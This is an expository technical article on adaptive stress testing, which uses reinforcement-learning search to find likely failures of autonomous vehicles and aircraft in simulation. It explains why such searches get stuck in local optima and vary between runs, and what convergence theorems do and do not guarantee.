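# Local optima and run-to-run variance in reinforcement-learning-based validation of autonomous systems

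## How a reinforcement-learning validation run works

Reinforcement-learning-based validation tests autonomous systems in simulation. An algorithm controls the conditions that a simulated car, aircraft or robot faces, such as wind, sensor noise or a pedestrian's path, and learns by trial and error which conditions make the system fail. Engineers use it mostly on systems that already work well, because those fail too rarely for ordinary testing to find many failures. Its best-known form, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely failure. Because of how the search works, it can stop at a failure that is far from the most likely, and a second search that differs only in its random numbers can end with a different result.

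The *system under test* is the autonomous system whose failures the engineers want to find. A *disturbance* is anything the search controls in the simulated environment, and the *solver* is the algorithm that chooses the disturbances. A *failure* is a simulated trajectory that ends in a state the engineers declared unacceptable in advance, such as a collision.

### Why search instead of waiting

The simplest test uses no learning. It draws disturbances from a probability model, simulates the system's response, and repeats until the system fails. This can take a very long time with a mature system. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) studied prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing for large aircraft. The paper cites a set of nearly six million simulated encounters in which one version of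 ACAS X had a near mid-air collision (two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) about once in 5,700 encounters. It also compares random simulation with a tree search on 100 encounters, giving both the same computing time. The tree search found more near mid-air collisions the longer it ran, while random simulation found none at any of the time limits tested.

Those runs were limited to what a laptop could compute, so the result doesn't mean that random simulation never works. Random simulation also produces failures in their natural proportions, so counting them gives an estimate of how often the system fails. A search deliberately pushes the simulation towards failure, so the number of failures it finds is a poor measure of how common they are.

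*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three validation tasks, each with a different search goal. Falsification searches for any trajectory that violates a stated requirement, however improbable. Most-likely-failure analysis searches for the violating trajectory with the highest likelihood under the disturbance model. Failure probability estimation estimates how likely the system is to fail. Adaptive stress testing is a form of most-likely-failure analysis, although some of its developers also call it a falsification method.

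A falsification run succeeds once it finds any genuine failure. In the search for the most likely failure, the first collision is only a candidate, because a more likely one may exist. Lee and colleagues give the practical reason for searching further. In many domains a failure is almost always reachable, since an oncoming car can swerve into the vehicle's lane at the last moment, and designers learn little from a list of such cases.

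### The crosswalk

A small example makes the rest easier to follow. A car approaches a crosswalk on a neighbourhood road at 25 miles per hour while one pedestrian tries to cross. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, introduced the scenario, and later papers reuse it with small changes. In the version that Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, describe, a simulation lasts up to 50 steps of a tenth of a second. At each step the solver sets six numbers:

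- the pedestrian's acceleration, along the road and across it
- the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position, in the same two directions
- the error in its measurement of the pedestrian's velocity, again in both directions

In the disturbance model of Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, each number has an expected value of zero, which means that pedestrians are expected to hold their course and sensors to read accurately. Values further from zero are less likely.

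A full trajectory is therefore a list of 300 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2<sup>300</sup> trajectories, roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros. The numbers are in fact continuous, so nobody can try every trajectory. Letting the pedestrian walk only in straight lines at various speeds would simplify the search, but Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) argue in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* that this makes validation faster but compromises safety, because real pedestrians sometimes take odd paths, and one of those may lead through a sensor's blind spot.

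The car's driving model in this example has a known flaw. It reacts only to pedestrians who are already in the road, so it can react too late to someone who steps quickly off the kerb. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues found collisions of this sort, and also collisions in which the pedestrian more or less walked into the car, from which the car's designer learns nothing. Both counted as failures because the researchers had defined failure as any collision. To report the two separately, they would have needed a rule for sorting them, such as who was to blame. A *kind of failure* is a group of failures that share a cause or pattern under such a rule, so the number of kinds a search has found depends on the rule as well as on the search.

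### The search as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a standard model of sequential decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that search for a policy with a high expected sum of discounted rewards by trying actions and observing the resulting states and rewards.

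In validation, the solver is the learning agent, and the car's software stays fixed as part of the environment. The state is that of the whole simulation, including the car, and the action is a disturbance. At each step of the crosswalk example, the solver outputs its six numbers. The simulator moves the pedestrian, adds the errors to the car's sensor measurements, lets the car's software respond, and advances the clock. It then returns how likely the six numbers were and whether a collision has occurred, and a reward function converts this information into a single score that the solver learns from. The simulation stops at a collision or after step 50.

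The simulator needs only three operations: reset, advance by a step, and report whether the simulation is over. The solver doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. If the disturbances account for all the randomness in the simulation, the same list of disturbances always replays the same trajectory, so the solver can use the list so far in place of that state. Lee and colleagues relied on this because they received ACAS X as a compiled program whose state was hidden. The same formulation is still in use, including for ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

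### The objective and the reward

Write $x_t$ for the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ for the state, $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ for the likelihood of the disturbance in that state, $E$ for the set of failure states and $T$ for the step at which the simulation ends. Adaptive stress testing then poses the problem

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E.$$

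In words: of all the lists of disturbances that end in failure, find the one with the largest product of likelihoods. A reinforcement learner can't take in a constraint of this sort directly, since it only adds up rewards. So the reward has three parts:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the simulation ends in failure} \\ -D & \text{if it ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every step before the end} \end{cases}$$

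Here $R_E$ is a bonus, which can be zero, and $D$ is a penalty. Higher values are better, and the logarithm has a plus sign, as in Lee and colleagues. The signs are not consistent across papers. For example, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) explain that more likely disturbances are penalized less, but their formula has a minus sign before the logarithm, which taken literally rewards the solver for unlikely ones.

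We can check whether maximising the sum of these rewards solves the original problem by setting $\gamma = 1$, so that every step counts in full. If $L$ is the sum of the log-likelihoods along a trajectory, a trajectory that fails scores $L + R_E$, and one that doesn't scores $L - D$.

When two trajectories both fail, they receive the same bonus, so the one with the larger $L$ scores higher. $L$ is a sum of log-probabilities, so it equals the logarithm of the product of those probabilities. Because the logarithm is strictly increasing, the trajectory with the larger $L$ also has the larger product. For example, a failure that needs two disturbances of probability 0.1 each (product 0.01, $L$ about −4.6) scores higher than one that needs disturbances of probability 0.5 and 0.01 (product 0.005, $L$ about −5.3).

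Now compare a failure with a trajectory that ends safely. The failure scores higher only if

$$R_E + D > L_{\text{safe}} - L_{\text{fail}}.$$

The right-hand side is normally positive, because a mature system fails only under unusual disturbances and an uneventful drive is more likely than any crash. Suppose the most likely safe drive has $L = -50$ and the most likely collision has $L = -90$. Then $R_E + D$ has to exceed 40 for the best-scoring trajectory to be the most likely failure, which is what the method is meant to find. If $R_E + D$ is only 30, the safe drive scores best, and even a perfect solver would return it.

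*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) sets the stronger requirement that even a highly unlikely failure should score higher than every trajectory without one. No finite penalty can guarantee this under a bell-shaped disturbance model, because log-likelihoods have no lower limit, but a large penalty comes close enough in practice. In the crosswalk experiments, the base penalty is 10,000 in the paper by Koren, Alsaif and colleagues and 100,000 in the two papers by Koren and Kochenderfer.

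Many implementations add a *heuristic reward*, an extra term meant to guide the search towards failures. Usually, this term makes the penalty for a simulation without a failure grow with the miss distance. In the crosswalk example of Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, each metre between car and pedestrian at the end of a collision-free simulation adds 1,000 to the penalty, and in Koren and Kochenderfer's 2019 version it adds 10,000, so a near miss scores better than a wide one. The term doesn't change the ranking among failures; it only separates trajectories without a failure, which would otherwise all score equally badly.

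Two departures from the theory affect that ranking. The crosswalk experiments replace the log-likelihood with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from its expected value relative to the usual spread. For a bell-shaped distribution, the log-likelihood falls with the square of this distance, but the reward in the 2019 and 2020 papers by Koren and Kochenderfer subtracts the distance itself. Suppose one pair of steps has distances of 4 and 0, and another has 2.5 and 2.5. The distances sum to 4 and 5, so the first pair gets the higher reward. The squares sum to 16 and 12.5, so the second pair is nearly six times as likely. The same two papers also use a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a disturbance at the last of 50 steps about 61 percent of the weight of one at the first. Neither choice is unreasonable, but even a solver that finds the best-scoring failure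 in these experiments may not have found the most likely one.

None of these rewards measures how serious a failure is. Lee and colleagues state that they do not distinguish between degrees of failure, so the rewards for a grazing collision and a direct hit differ only according to how likely each is.

### Two kinds of solver

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of disturbance lists, starting from the empty list. In the version of Lee and colleagues, each iteration runs one simulation from the start and walks down the tree as it goes. At each node it either tries a new disturbance or picks, among those it has already tried there, the one with the highest value of

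$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}.$$

$Q$ is the average total reward that followed disturbance $x$ in earlier iterations, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the search chose $x$ there. The second term is large for disturbances that the search has seldom tried, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of this term. The search adds new disturbances slowly, only while the node has fewer than $kN(s)^{\alpha}$ of them. With the settings for the two-aircraft tests ($k = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.85$, 2,000 iterations), it tries about 320 different disturbances at the first step, out of a continuous range. When the search reaches a list that isn't yet in the tree, it adds the list and finishes the simulation with randomly drawn disturbances. It then uses the total reward to update the averages along the path it took. The tree doesn't store these random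 endings, but the best trajectory often comes from one of them, so the algorithm separately records the best-scoring trajectory so far.

A policy-gradient solver keeps no tree. It trains a neural network with weights $\theta$ that puts out, at each step, the centre of a bell-shaped distribution from which the solver draws the next disturbance. The solver simulates a batch of trajectories, scores them, and shifts the weights in the direction

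$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the likelihood with which the network chooses $x_t$, and the advantage $A_t$ is an estimate of how much better things went after $x_t$ than they usually do from that state. Disturbances that led to better results than usual become more probable in the next batch and the others less so. The two common variants, trust region policy optimization and proximal policy optimization, restrict how far one update can move the policy, because the advantage is a noisy estimate and a large step on a bad estimate can ruin a good policy. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues settled on a batch size of 4,000 after smaller batches gave too much variance. What the training improves is an average over the trajectories that the network tends to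 produce, whereas the engineer wants a single trajectory, so here too the solver's answer is the best one that has come up in any batch.

### What a run returns

A *run* is one complete search by a solver, from a fresh start to the end of its budget. It contains many simulations: 2,000 in each of the two-aircraft searches. Both solvers make random choices all the way through, and a random number generator supplies them. The *seed* is the number that starts this generator. Runs that differ only in their seed are repeats of the same search. (The tree search of Lee and colleagues also uses seeds in another role. It picks a fresh one for the simulator at every step as a way of selecting the disturbance, and those belong to the answer.)

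The *global optimum* is the best solution in the whole search space, which in adaptive stress testing means the most likely failure. A *local optimum* is a solution that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. What counts as a small change depends on the solver. For a policy-gradient method, it is a small shift in the network's weights, which may alter all 300 numbers of the crosswalk trajectory at once. The *basin of attraction* of a local optimum is the set of starting points from which a search ends at that optimum. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer say that adaptive stress testing is "susceptible to local convergence".

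The *optimality gap* of a run is the difference in the search's objective between the result it returned and the global optimum. When the reward uses true log-likelihoods without discounting and the run has returned a failure, the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods, so a gap of 2.3 means that some other failure is ten times as likely as the one found. Computing the gap requires knowing the global optimum, which is what the engineer is using the run to find. The optimum is known in advance only when the problem is designed that way. In Koren and Kochenderfer's easy version of the crosswalk problem, for example, the pedestrian starts at a point from which average behaviour leads to a collision, so the best possible score is zero and the gap is the absolute value of the run's score.

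*Run-to-run variance* is the spread of outcomes over repeats of the same search. Runs can differ in their scores, in the failures they find, or in both. For example, two crosswalk runs might end with nearly equal scores, one because the pedestrian darts forward and the other because the car misjudges where the pedestrian is. Comparing only the scores would miss this difference.

A run returns the highest-scoring trajectory it has found, along with the score. For one near-collision, Lee and colleagues report a probability density of 5.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup>. This density can be compared with those of other trajectories under the same model, but the search may have missed a likelier one. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer value the most likely failure partly because no other failure can be likelier, but that bound holds only if the search has found the global optimum. The returned trajectory also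 may not be a failure. Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near-collision in 18. For the other 82, the algorithm still returned its best trajectory, and they write that they could not tell whether it had missed a near-collision or whether none was reachable from that starting position.

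## Why a search can stop short of the most likely failure

Suppose a simulation has only one disturbance, $x$, which follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The system under test fails if $x$ is at most −2 or at least 3. The most likely failure is $x = -2$, because the density falls with distance from zero. A local search looks for this failure by changing $x$ in small steps. While the system is safe, the search moves $x$ towards the nearer failure region. Once the system fails, the search moves $x$ towards more likely values, but only as far as the system keeps failing.

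A search that starts at 0 moves left and stops at −2, the most likely failure, while one that starts at 1 moves right and stops at 3. The dividing point is 0.5, halfway between the two failures. If the starts come from the same normal distribution, 31 percent of runs start above 0.5 and return 3. The failure at 3 has about one twelfth the density of the one at −2, since $e^{(9-4)/2} = e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$. The optimality gap of these runs is 2.5.

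More time doesn't help a run that has reached 3. A small step to the right gives a less likely failure, and a small step to the left gives no failure. To get to −2, the search would have to cross five units of safe values, all of which score worse than 3. So 3 is a local optimum, and everything above 0.5 is its basin of attraction. A run that used up its budget at 2.6 also returns a poor answer, but because it ended too early. A few more steps would have brought it to 3.

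Real validation problems have the same difficulty in many more dimensions. Corso and colleagues describe the optimization problem as generally non-convex, with possibly many local minima. They refer to minima because they minimise a cost function, where others maximise a reward. One cost function they give for finding the most likely failure has the same two stages as the example, measuring how close the system is to failing until it fails, and the likelihood of the disturbances after that.

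Engineers in structural reliability, who calculate how likely a bridge or building is to fail, met this problem long before anyone used reinforcement learning for validation. They rescale the uncertain loads and material strengths to standard normal variables. The most probable failure point is then the one nearest the origin, and *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (2023) defines the reliability index as the distance between the two in standard deviations. In the example the index is 2. An engineer whose search stopped at 3 would estimate the probability of failure from that distance at 0.13 percent, when it is really 2.4 percent. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) notes that several local minima may exist when the performance function, which measures how far the structure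 is from failing, is nonlinear. A common precaution is to restart the search from different initial guesses.

### Before the first failure

The local search in the example could measure the distance to the nearest failure. Without that distance, the reward for a safe $x$ is the log-likelihood minus a constant penalty. The penalty doesn't guide the search, and the log-likelihood rises as $x$ approaches 0 from either side. A local search that starts anywhere between −2 and 3 therefore ends at 0, which is safe and the most likely value. About 98 percent of starts lie in that range. The failure at −2 still scores higher if the penalty is large enough, but no small step from 0 reaches it.

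In their Go-Explore study, Koren and Kochenderfer describe how a solver that earns rewards for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never find a failure.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when the agent is learning to drive rather than to test a driving system. According to *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025), several steps of bad reward in dense traffic can discourage exploration, and the agent may settle on overly conservative driving. In both settings, the total reward has to fall for a while before it can rise.

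A heuristic reward is the usual remedy, but it has to be strong enough. Let $d(x)$ be the distance to the nearest failure and $w$ the weight of the heuristic. Leaving out constants, the reward for a safe value is

$$-\frac{x^2}{2} - w\,d(x).$$

With $w = 1$, the search stops at −1 or 1, where the gain from moving closer to failure equals the loss in likelihood, but neither value is a failure. The search reaches −2 from the left basin only if $w$ is at least 2, and 3 from the right basin only if $w$ is at least 3. A weak heuristic therefore creates local optima that are near misses. This is probably not a problem in the two earlier crosswalk studies, where the penalty for each metre of miss distance far outweighs the likelihood terms. It could matter more where the heuristic has no obvious scale.

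### When the heuristic leads to the wrong failure

Even a strong heuristic can lead the search to the wrong local optimum. Lee and colleagues write that an appropriate miss distance can greatly accelerate the search, but the closest failure in metres may not be the most likely one.

Suppose the search in the example follows the gap in metres between a car and a pedestrian. This gap is widest at $x = -1$ and shrinks steadily to zero at −2 and 3. The failures and their likelihoods are the same as before, but every start above −1 now leads to 3. That is 84 percent of starts, including the expected value, $x = 0$. An engineer who always starts at 0 will get 3 every time.

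*Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (Gerasimov and Vořechovský, 2023) makes the same criticism of methods in structural reliability. It draws three performance functions that describe the same failure region, and argues that replacing one with another may change the result of any method that relies on the function's numerical values. Searches for the most probable failure point rely on these values falling towards that point, and subset simulation relies on them in the same way. Subset simulation starts with random samples around the origin and moves towards failure in stages, using the samples closest to failing at each stage. The paper adds that repeated runs of subset simulation may not help if the search always starts from the origin.

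*The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) examines how this staged approach can fail. Breitung later designed a test function to break the method. According to *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021), the function has two failure boundaries, one with a large failure probability and one with a negligible probability. The performance function is steep in the direction of the negligible one, so subset simulation moves toward it and misses the other. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) reports 100 runs on a piecewise linear function of this kind. The distribution of the failure probability estimates has two peaks, because some runs sample the neighbourhood of the most likely failure, while others miss it and produce estimates that are much too low.

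Subset simulation aims to estimate a probability and is not reinforcement learning. But like a solver that uses a heuristic reward, it relies on a number that is supposed to improve as the search approaches the failure that matters.

Validation searches often optimize *robustness*, which measures how far a trajectory is from violating a stated requirement. Corso and colleagues warn that robustness can be non-smooth and can be dominated by variables with large values. For example, if a requirement concerns both engine speed in thousands of revolutions per minute and road speed in tens of metres per second, the search may respond almost entirely to engine speed.

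Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, argue that a heuristic is difficult to design without limiting the scope of the failures. They tested a learned driving controller on a simulated three-lane highway with 40 vehicles, where a tree search chose the manoeuvres of the eight vehicles nearest the car. They compared two rewards for the search, one using the distance to the vehicle ahead and the other relying mainly on a classifier they had trained on people's judgements of which situations were dangerous. Both were tested from the same starting positions. In one of these, the median share of time steps that broke a set of safe-driving rules was 21 percent with the distance reward and 32 percent with the classifier.

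So changing the reward can lead the same solver to different failures. But because both rewards leave out likelihood and add up over the whole trajectory, changing the reward also changes which failure scores best. The different results therefore don't show that the distance reward trapped the solver in a local optimum. A left-turn driving test gives clearer evidence, since a distance reward did mislead the solver there.

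### After the first failure

Lee and colleagues write that once the solver finds its first failure, "all optimization effort" goes into raising the likelihood of the path. In principle the solver could do this by looking for an unrelated failure, but in practice it mostly works on the one it has.

For a policy-gradient solver, this happens because the penalty is so large. Suppose a batch holds 500 trajectories, the penalty for a safe ending is 100,000, and there is no heuristic. If one trajectory ends in a collision, it scores about 100,000 more than the others, which differ among themselves by perhaps a hundred. Nearly all of the update then makes this collision and similar trajectories more probable. The collision's own likelihood has little effect at this point, because differences in likelihood are so small compared with the penalty.

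The policy then explores less. It finds new disturbances only by drawing from a distribution, and many implementations train the spread of that distribution along with its centre. The spread shrinks when draws near the centre score best. Suppose the policy in the two-failure example has settled on a centre of 3.2. The chance of drawing −2 or less is about one in ten million with a standard deviation of 1, and about one in 10<sup>25</sup> with a standard deviation of 0.5. The policy could still find the better failure in principle, but not within any realistic budget. An entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the draws varied, slows this narrowing. The deep solver in Koren and Kochenderfer's Go-Explore study did not use one.

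Tree search keeps trying alternatives for longer, but its settings can make it almost as narrow. Lee and colleagues note that the exploration term has less effect as visits accumulate. In the Go-Explore study, the constant $c$ that weights this term is 100. After 50,000 visits to a node, the bonus for a disturbance tried only once there is about 330. A single collision raises the average of its branch by roughly 100,000 divided by the number of visits to that branch. The branch therefore stays ahead of such a disturbance for a few hundred visits, even if it produces no other collision.

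The search also tries few disturbances at each node of the tree. With the study's widening parameters, $k$ and $\alpha$ both 0.5, a node with 10,000 visits has tried about 50, each a list of six numbers. Lee and colleagues' setting of $\alpha = 0.85$ would have allowed about 1,250. More disturbances aren't always better, because each then gets fewer visits and its average becomes less reliable.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) states that falsification methods in general, including adaptive stress testing, have the drawback that they tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the failure space unexplored.

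A search can find a most likely failure and still miss others that are equally likely. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) uses a test problem with two variables that fails when the absolute value of their product reaches 12. It has four most likely failure points, one in each quadrant and all equally far from the origin. Standard subset simulation didn't reach all four regions, but because the regions are equally important, it didn't underestimate the failure probability. A search for the most likely failure that returned any one of these points would have an optimality gap of zero, but it would leave the engineer unaware of the other three.

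### Long simulations

Corso and colleagues point out that the space of disturbance trajectories grows exponentially with the number of time steps. Failures are hard to find in a space this large because they aren't spread evenly through it. A failure often needs many disturbances that push the same way, and random draws mostly cancel each other out.

In one example, a pedestrian has to gain a certain speed within five seconds to end up in front of the car. The solver gives the pedestrian a random push at every time step, and the pushes are independent and equally variable. The standard deviation of the final speed is then proportional to the length of a step times the square root of the number of steps. If we halve the step from 0.1 to 0.05 seconds without changing the street, the car or the five seconds, the number of steps doubles from 50 to 100, and the standard deviation falls by a factor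 of $\sqrt{2}$. A gain in speed that was three standard deviations above the mean, with a chance of about 1 in 740, is now 4.2 above it, with a chance of about 1 in 90,000.

A run that finds nothing for this reason isn't necessarily at a local optimum. If the solver keeps sampling widely, more simulations may be enough. Lee and colleagues' tree search was at least partly limited by the number of simulations, since it found more near-collisions the longer it ran.

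Without a heuristic, a policy-gradient solver may become less likely to find a first collision the longer it runs. Until it finds one, it can learn only from the likelihood term, which draws the policy towards expected disturbances and narrows its spread. A search that at first failed only because its budget was too small can then get stuck in a local optimum.

### The Go-Explore crosswalk study

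Koren and Kochenderfer tested three solvers on the crosswalk simulation. The deep solver is a recurrent neural network trained with proximal policy optimization. The other two are Monte Carlo tree search and Go-Explore, which returns to promising points in earlier simulations and explores from there. Each solver ran for 100 iterations with a batch size of 500.

Whenever a solver found a failure, Koren and Kochenderfer refined it with the backward algorithm, which trains a policy from the end of a known failure back towards its start. They describe this second stage as a hill-climbing step. It also ran for 100 iterations with a batch size of 5,000.

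They compared the solvers in three scenarios. In the easy one, average behaviour already leads to a collision. The other two require unlikely disturbances.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's distance from the centre of the car's lane at the start | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Longest simulation | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 100 steps of 0.05 s |
| Distance heuristic | Yes | No | No |
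| Deep solver | Best of the three, not near 0 | No failure | No failure |
| Tree search | Failure, little improvement afterwards | Likelier failure than Go-Explore's | No failure |
| Go-Explore | Failure, lowest score | Failure | Failure |
| After refinement | Deep solver and tree search very near 0; Go-Explore better, but below the unrefined deep solver | Both better, tree search still ahead | Go-Explore better |

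The easy scenario shows the optimality gap most clearly because its best possible reward is known to be 0. All three solvers found a collision quickly, but none came near 0. The ideal solution is to leave the pedestrian and the sensors undisturbed, but the solvers draw six random numbers at every step, and the reward subtracts their distance from the expected values. If the draws vary as much as the disturbance model predicts, this distance averages about 2.35 per step, so a few dozen steps of unnecessary disturbances lower the reward substantially. Tree search and Go-Explore draw their exploratory disturbances uniformly, which makes a long series of near-zero values extremely unlikely. Much of the gap therefore probably came from unnecessary noise around an adequate collision rather than from finding the wrong kind of collision.

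The results after refinement fit this explanation. Refinement starts from the trajectory already found, and it brought the tree search's result very near 0. Better trajectories could therefore be reached from that trajectory, but the tree search was not good at finding them. Tree search and Go-Explore had both improved little since their first failure, which looks like a local optimum from the score alone. The deep solver was still improving over its 100 iterations, so at least part of its gap may come from stopping too early.

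Refinement also used ten times the batch size of the original search. The study has no comparison with the original solvers at the same extra budget, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the method rather than the additional simulation. For the deep solver in particular, a longer ordinary run might have narrowed the gap.

In the medium scenario, the deep solver found no failure in 100 iterations. Koren and Kochenderfer attribute this to the missing heuristic, which is plausible given the pull of the likelihood term. However, the medium scenario also starts the pedestrian two metres further away, so average behaviour no longer causes a collision. A run with the greater distance and the heuristic left on would have separated the effects of the two changes. Without the heuristic, tree search still found a more likely failure than Go-Explore. Go-Explore's result therefore can't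 have been the global optimum, although nobody knows how far either solver was from it.

The comparison between the medium and hard scenarios is cleaner because only the number of steps changes. Both scenarios have the same starting position and no heuristic, but the hard one divides the same five seconds into twice as many steps. This change kept tree search from finding any failure within 100 iterations, while Go-Explore still found one. Adjusted for the number of steps, Go-Explore's scores were very similar to those in the medium scenario.

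That is good evidence that Go-Explore handles long simulations better, at least in this case, but it doesn't show much about how close the failure was to the most likely one. On the medium version of the same crossing, tree search had found a more likely failure. A more likely failure probably exists in the hard version too, since smaller steps give the solver finer control over the same pedestrian. Koren and Kochenderfer also don't mention repeating the runs with other seeds, so a second set might have ranked the solvers differently.

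## What convergence theorems guarantee and what they leave open

Both families of solver have convergence theorems. Let $g_n$ be the optimality gap after $n$ simulations. A solver *converges in the limit* if $g_n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. It has a *rate* if a bound such as $g_n \le C n^{-\gamma}$ holds at every finite $n$, at least with high probability. Anyone who knows $C$ and $\gamma$ can then calculate a sufficient simulation budget in advance. A *certificate* is a number $U$ that no failure's score can exceed, so a run that returned a score of $R$ has a gap of at most $U - R$.

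Convergence in the limit is a weak property that even plain random simulation has. Suppose one random simulation in a billion ends in a failure close to the most likely one. Random simulation will eventually find such a failure, but 2,000 simulations have a 99.9998 percent chance of missing it.

Adaptive stress testing always gives an upper bound on how likely any failure can be, though usually not a useful one. The bound is the likelihood of the most likely trajectory under the disturbance model. If that trajectory has a log-likelihood of −50 and the most likely collision found in the run has −90, some other failure could still be up to $e^{40}$, or about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup>, times as likely as that collision. The bound is tight only when the most likely trajectory is itself a failure, as in the easy crosswalk scenario.

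### Does the tree search converge?

The tree search in adaptive stress testing ranks disturbances by their average reward plus the bonus $c\sqrt{\log N(s)/N(s,x)}$. It adds new disturbances slowly, a technique called progressive widening. Lee and colleagues state that this method converges to the optimal solution as the number of iterations increases, and they cite *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees* (Couëtoux, Hoock and colleagues, 2011). But the preprint of that paper says that the formal proof "has not been given" and calls it the main further work.

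The preprint contains a problem on which progressive widening fails. A player makes two moves of length 0 to 1, each with a little random noise, and collects a reward after each move. The reward is 70 at positions below 1, zero between 1 and 1.7, and 100 beyond that. The best plan is to stop just short of 1 and then jump past 1.7, for a total of 170. The tree search settled on two moves that stay below 1, for a total of 140, and did worse with more computing time. Because of the noise, every simulation reaches a new position after the first move, so the search never improves its second move from there. Couëtoux and colleagues solved this by also limiting the number of next states, so that simulations revisit old ones. Lee and colleagues' solver doesn't need this fix, because replaying the same list of disturbances always leads to the same state.

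Tree search with a logarithmic bonus is called UCT, and its inventors published a convergence proof for finite sets of actions in 2006. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) explains why that proof is incomplete. The rewards recorded at a node depend on choices further down the tree, which change as the search learns. The proof requires large deviations of these rewards to be exponentially unlikely, and this probably doesn't hold even for a tree with a single decision. UCT may still converge, since a logarithmic bonus keeps growing for any branch that the search rarely tries. But Shah and colleagues could prove convergence only with a larger bonus, proportional to $N(s)^{1/4}/\sqrt{N(s,x)}$. With the Go-Explore study's settings, a disturbance tried once in 50,000 visits would get a bonus of about 1,500 instead of about 330.

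*Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration* (Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud, 2013) proves convergence for continuous disturbances, with the logarithm in the exploration term replaced by a power of the number of visits. The proof requires a fully observable process with a bounded number of steps. Lee and colleagues' formulation meets both requirements if the state is the list of disturbances so far. The proof also requires that, at every node, a newly drawn action has a probability of at least $\min(1, \theta\Delta^{p})$ of having a value within $\Delta$ of the best, where $\theta$ and $p$ are positive and the same for all nodes.

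This last condition is hard to meet when a failure is worth 100,000 points. From some states, only a small fraction of the possible disturbances still leads to a collision, and any other disturbance incurs nearly the whole penalty. If the disturbances have hard limits, that fraction can be arbitrarily small, and then no positive $\theta$ works for every state.

If the conditions hold, the search's preferred first action after $n$ iterations is optimal to within a constant times $n^{-1/(10d)}$, where $d$ is the number of decisions. For the 50 steps of the crosswalk, the exponent is −1/500, so halving the bound takes 2<sup>500</sup> times as many iterations, or about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup>. The search may do far better than the bound, but an engineer can't use the theorem to decide how many iterations to run.

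### How an early reward can hide a better one

That rate is an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't show that tree search ever converges this slowly. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed an example on which it provably does, and Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected the proof.

The example is a chain of $D$ decisions, each between leaving and continuing. With $D = 10$, leaving at the first decision gives a reward of 0.9, leaving at the second gives 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the tenth. Continuing all ten times gives the best reward, 1. At every decision, continuing looks worse than leaving until the search has continued all ten times once. At the first decision, for instance, leaving gives 0.9, while everything the search has found by continuing gives 0.8 or less.

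The search therefore continues only when the bonus makes up the difference of at least $1/D$. Let $N_0$ be the number of visits to the first decision and $N_1$ the number to the second. With the usual bonus for rewards between 0 and 1, the search can continue at the first decision only if

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_0}{N_1}} \ge \frac{1}{D}, \quad\text{which means}\quad N_0 \ge e^{N_1/(2D^2)}.$$

The same inequality holds for every later pair of neighbouring decisions. Orseau and Munos combine it with the simpler fact that the search visits each decision at least twice as often as the next, because leaving looks better and so the search continues at most half the time.

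Take $D = 16$. Just before the search first reaches the reward of 1, it has visited the last decision once. Doubling from there gives at least 8,192 visits to the third decision. The exponential inequality then takes over, with $2D^2 = 512$. The second decision needs at least $e^{16}$ visits, about 8.9 million, and the first needs at least $e^{17{,}356}$. The same calculation for slightly shorter chains shows how suddenly the problem appears:

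| Decisions in the chain | Endings in a full binary tree | Trials before UCT first reaches the reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16,384 | at least 34,000 |
| 15 | 32,768 | at least 450 million |
| 16 | 65,536 | at least 10<sup>7,537</sup> |

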